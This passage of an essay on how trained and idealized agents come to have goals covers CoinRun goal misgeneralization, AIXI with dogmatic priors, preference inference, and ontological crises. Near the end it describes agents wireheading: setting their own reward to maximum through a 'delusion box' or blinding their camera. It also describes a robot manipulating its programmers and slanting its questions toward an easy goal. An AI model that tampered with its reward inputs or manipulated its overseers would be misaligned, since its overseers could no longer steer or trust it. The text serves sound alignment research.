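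In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the training algorithm is the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among possible networks is the base objective. In CoinRun, the base objective is the total reward given by the coded function. The trained network may itself search through possible plans or outputs and score them by a criterion stored inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word proposed as the opposite of "meta") and its criterion the mesa-objective. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the mesa-objective, because it led to good performance in the training environment.

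An agent can have a behavioural objective, the one its behaviour appears to optimize, without running such a search. The CoinRun actor may have learned only a large set of reactions, such as jumping at the edge of a pit and otherwise pressing right. It would then have a behavioural objective but no mesa-objective. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. KataGo with its search on is an optimizer by design, because Wu wrote both the search and the scoring rule.

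Editing the two objectives after training has different effects. If a programmer reversed the sign of the utility in KataGo's search, KataGo would, given enough search, choose moves that lead to a loss, even with its network unchanged. If she reversed or deleted the CoinRun reward, the agent would play exactly as before because, as Hubinger and colleagues put it, the output of a trained system no longer depends on the base objective.

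A trained agent can pursue its reward without access to the reward function, because its effective goal depends on where it would go in other levels, and it can learn to go reliably where the reward is. The agents that trained with moved coins had no access to the function, and they went for the coin. The lack of access means only that nothing in the agent keeps its goal in line with the reward once training ends.

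A designer could let the agent see its reward by displaying it on the screen. In CoinRun this would help very little, because the display would stay at 0 until the agent touched the coin and the level ended. In a game that gave rewards more often, the agent could learn to use the display, but it might also learn to seek a high number there rather than what the number was meant to measure.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish a system's purpose (what it is optimized to do) from its goal (what it optimizes for). This distinction is hard to keep on Chandler's account, where a tacit desire depends on function. Training kept the tendency to run right because it led to coins, so getting coins looks like the function of that tendency. Chandler would seemingly have to say that the agent desires coins as it runs past them.

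### Why the reward didn't correct it

In the original training levels, running to the end and going for the coin earned the same reward, so which one the agent learned depended on what the network and the training method picked up more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the real objective, or that give more frequent feedback. In one of their mazes, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

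The reward function may not even determine what the right behaviour would have been. Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of the 102 cases that counted. Langosco and colleagues say that this is goal misgeneralization *if* the agent was meant to collect lines. Training did not distinguish between shape and colour, so someone had to decide what the reward would be in mazes with gems. The moved coin required no such decision, because the same code rewards touching the coin wherever it is.

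*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines the case where training only rarely includes levels that separate the two goals. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in one training level in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the end and never finds the moved coin by accident earns an average of 9.99 out of 10. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can leave this agent unchanged. The paper proves that if such levels are rare enough, training for the highest average reward can result in this kind of goal misgeneralization.

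It proposes training against regret, the difference between the best reward possible in a level and the reward the agent gets. The agent that runs right has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 10 in levels with a moved coin. When moved-coin levels are rare, its average regret is tiny, but its worst regret is still 10. Minimax regret training aims to minimize the worst regret, so the rare levels matter even though they barely affect the average. The paper proves that a policy close enough to this standard is robust to goal misgeneralization.

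This is consistent with the earlier finding that moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference. Under the theorem, training for average reward can leave the wrong goal in place, but in CoinRun a possible gain of 0.2 points per level was apparently enough to prevent this most of the time. Minimax regret also needs some levels where the two goals lead to different behavior. If the coin is at the far right in every level that training can generate, both agents have a regret of 0 everywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent kept learning in levels with moved coins without any reward information there, and reports that it learned the correct goal.

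### Whether the runner is only mistaken

KataGo's losses looked like mistakes about positions, and one could try to describe the CoinRun agent the same way. Perhaps it wants the coin and believes that coins are always at the far right, or perhaps it doesn't recognize a coin that isn't next to a wall.

The permeable wall counts against the first suggestion. An agent looking for a coin at the wall would have some reason to stop or turn back when it found none, but this agent never did. The coin was also visible on screen in the levels where the agent ran past it. To keep the hypothesis, we would have to add that the agent always expects the coin to be further right, whatever it sees. That makes the description longer without predicting anything that "it runs right" doesn't.

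The second suggestion is harder to exclude. An agent that can't recognize a coin away from a wall might keep running in search of something it does recognize. We could settle a question like this about KataGo because its scoring rule is separate from its network. An engineer could keep the rule, replace the network with one that judges rings correctly, and see whether KataGo saves its stones. The CoinRun actor has no separate part for recognizing coins that someone could improve without changing its goal. If further training makes it go for the coin, we can say either that it has learned what coins look like or that it has started to want them, and its behaviour in CoinRun will fit both descriptions.

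## A reward maximizer ruled by its prior beliefs

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an idealized agent, in 2000. Unlike the CoinRun agent, AIXI has beliefs and an objective that are separate by definition. It has a clear objective, unlimited computation for planning and no bugs, yet a bad prior can make it follow almost any set of rules and earn far less reward than it could.

### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1. Its coded objective is the total of all future rewards, with later ones usually counting less. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a program could simulate. In the standard version, the prior weight of an environment ν is

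w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Ten extra bits make an environment about a thousand times less probable. The weighted sum of all these environments' predictions is a universal mixture, ξ, and AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ. As observations come in, the environments that predicted them gain weight at the expense of the others.

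No computer could run AIXI. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that no program can even converge on AIXI's choices by running for longer and longer, although a program can converge on the choices of an agent whose expected reward is within a small margin of AIXI's. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), including Hutter, extend the theory of AIXI in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings.

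The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or in theoretical terms, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. This choice matters little for an agent that only predicts, because using a different machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

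### A world that punishes disobedience

The main example is the *dogmatic prior*. According to the theorem, for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any number ε greater than 0, there is another universal mixture, ξ′, under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one whenever two conditions hold. The agent must have followed π so far, and following π must have an expected value of more than ε under ξ. Values range from 0 (no reward ever) to 1 (the maximum reward forever).

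The proof builds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ until the agent does something π would not do. From then on, ν pays a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The prior still includes ξ, so it gives every computable environment some weight. With ε = 0.1, the hell world has a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture has 0.05, so their shares of the total are 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.909 and about 0.091.

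Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one gives an average reward of 0.2, the right one would give 0.9, and π is the policy of always pulling the left lever. The agent has pulled the left lever often enough to know its average reward, and we can generously assume that the ordinary mixture already predicts 0.9 for the right one.

| Action | Hell world (0.909) | Ordinary mixture (0.091) | Expected value |
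|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling left | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Switch to right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.082 |

The agent pulls left. Even if the ordinary mixture predicted the maximum reward for the right lever, switching would be worth only about 0.091, which is less than ε.

Experience doesn't help either. While the agent obeys, the hell world and the ordinary mixture assign the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation favours one over the other. After a million pulls of the left lever, the hell world still has a weight of 0.909. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it generally doesn't learn what would follow from actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove a related convergence result for their agents, which eventually respond almost optimally to their own beliefs. This result doesn't by itself rule out a false belief about an untried lever.

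The agent can stop obeying if it expects too little reward from obedience. If the left lever deteriorates until the agent expects only 0.05 from it, switching becomes the better choice, with an expected reward of 0.082. But if the ordinary mixture predicted only 0.5 for the right lever, the expected reward from switching would be 0.045, and the agent would keep choosing the left lever.

Leike and Hutter draw two corollaries that make the result more general. By Corollary 8, for any computable policy and any margin, some universal mixture gives an AIXI whose value is within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. This holds because distant rewards count for little. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps makes up less than 1% of the total, so the agent only needs to copy the policy for 44 steps. There are only finitely many histories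 of that length, so a single ε can be set below the value of obeying in all of them.

Corollary 9, titled "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI", covers agents with a finite lifetime. For any policy, some universal mixture makes that policy's action the only optimal one at every step of the agent's life, provided the agent has followed the policy so far.

A second bad prior, the *indifference prior*, also requires a finite lifetime. An agent with this prior in effect believes that, at each step, a fresh coin toss decides whether its two possible actions swap their effects. Whatever the agent does, the environment in effect receives a random action, and past tosses don't help predict the next one. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. If its program does this by taking the first action on the list, it will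 take that action all its life, and an observer could not have predicted this from knowing only that the agent maximizes reward.

Nobody would choose either prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. Still, it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with them. Requiring that the machine defining the prior be able to imitate an ordinary one with little extra code would not exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs only 4 extra bits when ε = 0.1. The ordinary machine needs more code to imitate the dogmatic one, since that code must include π, but π may be very simple. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary.

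The result applies to other agents that learn by updating a prior, not just to AIXI. If such an agent is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it predict only a third of the bits correctly, fewer than it would by guessing. However, an agent learns to do as well as possible if it considers only environments where it can always get back to any earlier state, and if it looks further ahead as time goes on. This is presumably because none of those environments contains a permanent hell.

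### Adding exploration

The agent never corrects its belief because it never tests it, so an obvious remedy is to make it explore. BayesExp, Tor Lattimore's modification of AIXI, explores, and its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero whatever machine defines the prior. But it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The lever agent believes that pulling the right lever carries a 91% risk of losing all future reward. If hell is real, exploring leads the agent into it. The standard of success allows this because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, and in hell all actions do equally badly.

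Leike proves a similar guarantee for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. The lever agent would pick an ordinary environment about once in eleven draws. The first time such a draw led it to pull the right lever and receive a reward, it could rule out the hell world. To derive a limit on the reward lost along the way from this guarantee, Leike has to assume that the environment allows the agent to recover from mistakes.

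### Strange beliefs or a strange goal

One could say that the lever agent wants reward and falsely believes that pulling the right lever would end the reward. One could also say that its effective goal is to follow π, since whoever picks the prior can dictate nearly everything the agent does.

Both descriptions fit an agent that always pulls the left lever, but they predict different behavior in other circumstances. If the left lever stops producing reward, an agent that simply wanted to follow π would keep pulling it, while the reward maximizer eventually switches. Or suppose the agent's arm jerks and pulls the right lever, producing a reward of 0.9. This result has probability zero in the hell world, so the agent's weight on that world immediately falls to zero. The reward maximizer pulls the right lever from then on, whereas an agent that wanted to follow π would go back to the left one.

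Changing the agent's beliefs directly would have the same effect. If a programmer replaced the dogmatic prior with the ordinary mixture and changed nothing else, the agent would switch levers as soon as it expected more reward from the right one. That alone might not prove much, because it takes an edit, as lengthening the coin planner's fixed horizon did. But the lever agent would also change course without an edit, after a single piece of evidence.

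So the agent resembles a man who keeps every rule of his religion only because he is afraid of hell. We would predict his behaviour quite well by assuming that he wants to keep the rules, but he would stop if he lost the fear. The same is true even when π pursues a goal. If π were a skilled policy for stacking stones, the agent would find its way around obstacles to reach the stones, and so would pass the test that the chess program failed when a knight blocked its queen. But it would still give up stacking if it once departed from π by accident and received a reward.

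The case is weakest for the agent in Corollary 9. If it never departs from π by mistake, it would never choose to leave π, however little reward π earns. The description "it follows π" then predicts all its behaviour. Whether this counts as a goal depends on π, since an arbitrary list of actions fails to count for the same reason as the bottle cap's objective.

### Trading probability for utility

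The tests above rule out a simple desire to follow π, but they don't show that the agent's *beliefs* are the strange part. Suppose a greenhouse robot is deciding whether to close the roof, and it thinks the probability of hail is 0.2. Closing the roof is worth 8 if it hails and 1 if it doesn't. Leaving it open is worth 0 if it hails and 2 if it doesn't. A second robot thinks the probability of hail is 0.8. Its utilities are a quarter of the first robot's if it hails and four times the first robot's if it doesn't.

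| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Close the roof | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 |
| Leave it open | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 |

The expected utilities are the same because 0.2 × u = 0.8 × u/4 and 0.8 × u = 0.2 × 4u. This holds for any action, so the robots rank all their options the same way. In general, one can replace the probability p of each state with any other positive probability q if one also multiplies every utility in that state by p/q.

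Watching the robots learn doesn't help either. If both see a dark cloud that is three times as likely when hail is coming as when it isn't, each triples its odds of hail. The factors of 1/4 and 4 still cancel, so the robots continue to agree.

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities from her preferences among actions, and many philosophers concluded that choices reveal beliefs. But the probabilities are unique only if an outcome has the same value in every state, which is often false. A thousand dollars may be worth much more to someone when she is sick than when she is healthy, so the amount of health insurance she buys doesn't show how likely she thinks she is to fall ill.

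One solution is to use preferences that go beyond choices. We could ask her whether she would rather be sick with a thousand dollars or healthy with a thousand dollars. She can't actually choose whether to fall ill, but we could learn something from her answer about how her utilities in the two states compare.

The dogmatic agent's strange beliefs can be exchanged for strange utilities in the same way. In the hell world, the agent receives ordinary rewards until it first disobeys and nothing afterwards. With ε = 0.1, the hell world has 10/11 of the weight and the ordinary mixture 1/11, so the expected value of any plan comes to

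(expected reward before the first disobedience) + 1/11 × (expected reward from then on)

with both expectations under the ordinary mixture. An agent with entirely ordinary beliefs would therefore make the same choices if its objective counted reward at one-eleventh of its normal value after the first disobedience.

This second agent has no false beliefs. It knows that the right lever pays 0.9 but values that at 0.082. It behaves like the first agent in every test. When the left lever pays only 0.05, it switches. After a slip, all its remaining rewards count for one-eleventh, so it has no reason to go back. We can say that both agents seek reward, but we can't tell from this behavior whether an agent is afraid of disobeying or just cares less about what happens afterward.

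### Splitting behaviour into planner and reward

The lever agent and its double choose rationally given their beliefs and utilities. If an agent may be irrational, there are far more ways to explain what it does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who already knows a person's entire policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The observer wants to split this policy into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers all her biases and errors, so it includes much of what the four-part agent has in its world model.

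Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy will produce it from any reward function. Leike and Hutter's Corollary 9 is similar, except that it holds the reward and the planning rule fixed and varies the prior. Kripke's sceptic about meaning relied on breakdowns and cases too large to test, but this result holds even for an observer who knows every response.

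One might hope to exclude absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as AIXI's prior does, and find that these absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- a planner that always returns the actual policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the policy does and 0 for anything else
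- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the shortest program for the person's policy has 10,000 bits. Any pair that fits will generate the policy if we add a short instruction, say 50 bits, to apply the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much shorter than 9,950 bits. Each absurd pair is just the policy with a few extra instructions, perhaps 10,100 bits in all, which is close to the minimum. A sensible pair also has a twin, about equally simple, that reverses both the planner and the reward, as with the misdirected delivery robot. In the twin, the person wants the opposite of what she seems to want.

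Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. Separating what they wanted from this bias requires specifying how strong the bias is and why it seems to affect chocolate more than wine. People from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and the same person may change her mind about it. An account of someone's desires thus contains information about whoever produced it, in addition to the information in that person's policy.

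Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't get rid of the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if long running times count against a program. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

Critics have objected that this argument would prove too much, because it would make a preference for simplicity as useless for finding the laws of nature as for finding what people want. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and absurd splits are possible there too, such as a "law" that produces the entire history whatever the initial conditions. One can accept this and say that simplicity helps us predict, in physics as in psychology, but doesn't single out the split we had in mind. That is more of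 a problem for psychology, because someone who wants to help a person needs to know which part of the explanation is the goal.

Another objection is that separating goals from skills can make a description shorter. When hockey teams change ends after the first period, a description that includes each team's aim needs one correction, while a description of the players' reactions needs many. This is plausible for hockey teams and for KataGo, whose scoring rule is much shorter than any list of its moves. The reply is that the most compact way to divide a human brain into parts may not match what we call preferences, and whether it does is an unsettled empirical question.

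Choosing the simpler description gives the wrong answer for the agent in Corollary 9, if we take its actual program as the standard. Any description of its dogmatic prior has to contain π, so "it follows π" is shorter than "it maximizes reward under a prior built around π", as long as the agent never deviates from π.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that nobody can know what other people want. People often agree in their judgements about one another, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. One such assumption would be that beliefs change quickly with new evidence while preferences change slowly. Applied to the lever agent, even this assumption leads to different conclusions in different circumstances. The agent's weight of 0.909 on the hell world never changes while it obeys, which makes the weight look like a preference, but after one rewarding slip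 the weight drops to zero, as we would expect of a belief.

### What the code adds

If we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its goals by observing its behaviour, perhaps we can by reading its program. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat. Bob is very unlikely to have them, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he will.

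They write two short programs that would each make Alice call. The first calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 0.5. Anyone reading the programs would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

This reading relies on the variable names. If "chance of winning" in the second program were really the chance that Bob has the better hand, the same code would describe a cautious player who wants the money. Checking this requires looking inside the function that estimates it or comparing its output with the results of many hands. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the code helps only if its symbols mean what they appear to mean.

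For the two lever agents, the code is more informative. One program contains a dogmatic prior and adds up rewards normally, while the other contains an ordinary prior and a factor of one-eleventh. No choice the agents made under their original objectives would reveal this difference, but an engineer can tell them apart by giving both a new objective, such as getting as little reward as possible. The first agent then pulls the right lever because it expects this to end all reward. The second stays with the left because it correctly expects the right lever to give more reward.

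The engineer must still decide which lines of code belong to the objective. If she replaced the reward function but overlooked the factor of one-eleventh in another file, the second agent would pull the right lever too. How the program uses the factor can settle whether the factor is a belief. The second agent would forecast a reward of 0.9 from the right lever, because its forecasts don't use the factor. The first agent would forecast 0.082, because the dogmatic prior affects its forecasts as well as its choices.

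A program doesn't have to store probabilities and utilities separately. The greenhouse robot needs only their product for each action and state, so it could store just those products and update them when it sees a cloud. It would close the roof on the same days as before, but neither its behaviour nor its code would determine whether it assigned hail a high probability or a very low utility.

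## A robot that removes blue from its own map

The objectives so far have counted things that clearly exist, such as coins, parcels and points on a Go board. An objective can also contain a term that doesn't refer to what its author meant, or to anything at all. A well-known example began as a robot with no coded objective.

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. It is programmed to move forward, sweep the camera around and check the average colour of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at whatever looks blue and then moves on. Someone watching would conclude that it exists to destroy blue things. Perhaps it is a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells marked with blue dye.

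Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, and does the same on every later visit. Adding a module with human-level intelligence and teaching it how projectors work doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because the firing routine doesn't use the module. Next, someone fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so yellow things look blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this, and afterwards it shoots yellow things.

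Alexander thinks it was a mistake to call the robot a blue-minimizer at all. He says that adding exceptions to the description for holograms and lenses would be like overfitting a curve. The people who built the robot had the goal of removing blue, but he calls the robot itself "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

A commenter on the essay objected that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, although it only opens and closes a switch. In the same way, the robot's goal would be to keep the number of blue objects at zero, and the hologram would be a disturbance it can't overcome. Alexander replied that a robot whose goal was to kill terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it, whereas this one would let anybody change its lens or its code.

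Alexander's standard is too demanding, since the coin planner wouldn't stop a hacker either if its world model covered only coins. The hologram is better evidence, because the blue robot keeps shooting at it even when another part of the robot has information about the projector. A trick also fooled KataGo, but KataGo played better whenever its search found the real result. Whatever one thinks about tacit goals in general, this robot reacts to blue pixels but doesn't have the goal of removing blue objects.

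### A utility function over coloured cells

Wei Dai replied in the comments that the puzzle remains even if the robot has a utility function. The robot in his version models the world as a two-dimensional grid of cells, each with an intrinsic colour. It always predicts that shooting at a blue cell will turn the cell some other colour, and its utility function assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot behaves like Alexander's, but it chooses its actions by their predicted results. Since the real world is not a grid of coloured cells, Dai asked what the robot "actually wants".

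One commenter guessed that the robot wants the fewest blue cells in the world according to its current model, but said this probably doesn't correspond to any coherent utility function over the real world. Another thought the robot wants to see less blue in its grid, so changing its camera would be as good as using its laser, unless the utility function required the grid to match reality. A third expected the robot to find a mirror and destroy its own camera.

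These answers conflict partly because Dai doesn't specify what the robot predicts when its camera stops working. Suppose a room contains five blue balls, and the robot can either shoot one ball per step or permanently close a shutter over its camera. At each step it loses 1 point for every blue cell that remains, and it plans five steps ahead. Its world model might give each cell whatever colour the camera currently shows, or it might keep each cell's last colour when the camera goes dark.

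| World model | Close the shutter | Shoot the five balls |
|---|---|---|
| Cells match the camera image | 0 | −(4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) = −10 |
| Cells keep their colour in the dark | −(5 × 5) = −25 | −10 |

The robot with the first model blinds itself, and the robot with the second shoots the balls, even though the utility function is the same line of code in both. For the first robot, "blue cell" in effect means part of a camera image, while for the second it means something that can exist unseen. A person who read only the utility function couldn't tell which meaning applied.

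The second robot's effective goal is to get rid of blue balls, at least in rooms like this one. That doesn't fully answer Dai's question, because a hologram or a coloured lens could still make the blue cells in its grid differ from the blue things in the room. Those errors would come from its world model, as KataGo's came from its network. But an engineer could correct KataGo's network without changing what counts as a win, whereas if she replaced the robot's grid with a model of light waves and surfaces, there would be no blue cells for its utility function to count.

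The commenter who proposed the current model also said that the robot would never agree to such an upgrade. This seems to assume that the robot can predict what the upgrade would do. Dai's grid represents colours but not the robot's own program, so the robot would probably let the engineer proceed.

Another commenter suggested examining from the outside how the robot's actions depend on the effects they would actually have. If those effects don't explain its choices, one could say that it is optimizing a world other than ours. An extremely rational version might even try to influence the inhabitants of some grid world who were simulating our world. Dai's robot lacks a model that would allow this, and it keeps shooting at things in our rooms.

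Someone else asked why anyone should care what the robot wants, since the robot doesn't. A person whose picture of the world changed in a strange way could say that she had some guesses about what she wanted but would defer to a smarter version of herself. The robot lacks the mental structure that produces such an answer. In reply, a commenter imagined a robot that gives a long, thoughtful answer of this kind whenever someone asks, then goes back to shooting blue. The answer would count as evidence of a goal only if it affected what the robot does.

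### A robot that revises its objective

In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), Stuart Armstrong supposes that the robot was trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded for blasting blue objects. It would then seem to be a utility maximizer after all, though a badly designed one. He asks what would happen if the robot improved its reward function as it learned, rather than relying on its designers to get the reward right.

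In his story, the robot notices that the blue things it shoots are mostly cells that look and change in a certain way. The match is imperfect, because some cancer cells are not blue and some of the dye floats freely in the body. The robot's reward also drops if it blasts too hard. It infers that the reward may be a noisy approximation to destroying cancer cells, acts conservatively while several goals remain possible, and asks its programmers which one they meant.

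Later the agent finds biases in the programmers' answers and starts consulting idealized versions of the programmers. Once it can predict and manipulate the real programmers so well that it learns nothing new from their feedback, it becomes permanently somewhat conservative about its goals. Throughout, it grows more suspicious of any possible goal that is too easy to achieve, which protects against solutions like the closed shutter.

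Armstrong says none of this would happen unless designers built it in. A later note on the post calls the proposal an "idea of a potential approach" rather than a worked-out theory. If the approach worked, "blue" in the original reward would be evidence about the goal rather than its definition. The robot's goal would then depend on how it weighed that evidence.

The robot's existing goal can interfere with this procedure. Armstrong (2015) explains in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values, which can affect how willing it is to learn new ones. For example, if free-floating dye is the easiest thing to destroy, a robot rewarded for removing blue has a reason to word its question so that the programmers say dye counts. Armstrong reports that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions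 over utility functions, but notes that this may be too restrictive.

Some revisions are also harder than others. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a continuum. At one end is whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, which has an obvious answer. At the other end, the whole way of describing the world changes, and it may be really unclear what to do.

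### Carrying a goal from one model to another

Peter de Blanc calls the difficult end of this range an ontological crisis. An ontology, in his sense, is the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions, including the kinds of things the model contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), he describes an agent taught classical physics that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its utility function is undefined until something translates it into the new model's terms.

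De Blanc proposes an automatic translation for simple models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, and it specifies how actions change the state and what the agent's sensors report in each. Let U be the utility function over the old states. The method looks for a map φ that assigns every new state a probability distribution over old ones. The utility of a new state n is then

U′(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U(o)

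where the sum runs over all the old states o. If the map treats a new state as equally likely to be either of two old states, the new state gets the average of their utilities.

To find φ, the method also uses a second map from the old states to the new ones. Ideally, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back would give the same prediction as using the new model directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also make the same predictions about sensor readings. The method measures each mismatch with the KL divergence and chooses the pair of maps with the lowest total, without using the names of the states.

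De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program found the map in the second column below. The third column shows the result of applying that map to his goal, and the last column shows the result for an invented goal, reaching the third of the four old locations.

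| New location | Corresponding old location | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation maps the old right end to the real right end, as one would hope. The invented goal is harder to translate because, before the agent discovers its mistake, it goes to different places depending on where it starts. From the left end it takes two steps and arrives in the middle of the real corridor, while from the right end it takes one step and arrives at location 4. In both cases it believes it has reached the third location, so its old behaviour doesn't determine which real location the goal was about. The translation favours location 4, but someone who had meant "two steps from the left end" would consider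 that the wrong choice.

The method also has trouble with the blue robot's lens. In the robot's grid, a blue cell produces a blue reading until the robot shoots it. A hologram produces a blue reading too, but shooting it doesn't stop the reading. A blue ball that the laser burns behaves like the cell in both respects, so a map based on structure would probably match blue cells to blue balls. But if the inverting lens is on the camera, yellow balls produce the blue readings and stop when shot, so the same method would translate "blue cell" as "yellow ball".

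De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it can't handle large models. Even for the corridor, his search found several solutions that no small change would improve, and he reports the best of ten runs. The method assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and he leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

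In a LessWrong discussion of Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a commenter called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. The corridor example gives some support to this view. The mathematics finds the closest match between two models, but nothing in it shows that this match preserves what the programmer cared about.

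### Two copies that fight over the same coins

A term can also refer to different things in two agents whose models are both accurate. In *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, Skalse (2018) imagines two copies of an agent with a goal like "gain resources" in the same environment. He defines optimizing a utility function as pushing the world towards states with higher utility. The two copies push in different directions, so they optimize different utility functions.

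In the comments, a user named Vaniver calls the copies Alice and Bob and has each maximize the dollars in its own wallet. If Alice holds seven dollars and Bob three, the line "dollars in my wallet" returns 7 when Alice runs it and 3 when Bob does. Robert Miles points out that such code doesn't assign numbers to states of the world until we specify which agent "my" refers to. A single function can do this if it takes both the state of the world and the agent as inputs. Alice and Bob then share that function, but each maximizes it with itself as the agent.

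Alice and Bob run identical code but have different effective goals, because Alice would pass up a chance to put money in Bob's wallet. If the programmer had replaced "my wallet" with the serial number of one particular wallet, their code would still be identical, but both would fill that wallet and their goals would not conflict.

Chris van Merwijk argues that the difference doesn't require an explicit word for "me". Two identical worms would also have different utility functions just by being in different places. Another commenter replies that, on Skalse's definitions, they would be optimizing the same function by taking different actions. This depends on what the worms do. If both head for the warmest spot in the garden, they push the world the same way, but if each only keeps its own body warm, they don't. Linda Linsefors gives the example of two agents that learn from rewards, each pursuing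 its own reward signal.

The commenter cousin_it thought that very intelligent copies wouldn't end up in conflict. Before making any observations, each could adopt a sum of all the copies' utilities, weighted by how likely it was to be each of them. Skalse replied that any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate if conflict would leave them worse off than cooperation. Van Merwijk added that an agent might not know it had copies, or might be unable to change its own code before making observations. If the copies did adopt the sum, they would have the same effective goal, but only because they had replaced the objective that mentioned "me".

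### An agent that can alter its own inputs

De Blanc notes that defining utility over what the agent perceives avoids ontological crises entirely. AIXI, for example, maximizes the reward in its input, which stays defined whatever new theory of physics the agent adopts. But he finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

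Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed such manipulation in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They give the agent a "delusion box", which stands between the environment and the agent's senses. If the environment sends the observation e, the agent receives

o = d(e)

where d is a short program that the agent chooses as part of each action. At first d passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of agent, all modelled on AIXI, and argue that three of them will use the box.

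| Agent | Gets utility for | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its input | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest such sequence |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next input correctly | Produces an input that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids using it consistently |

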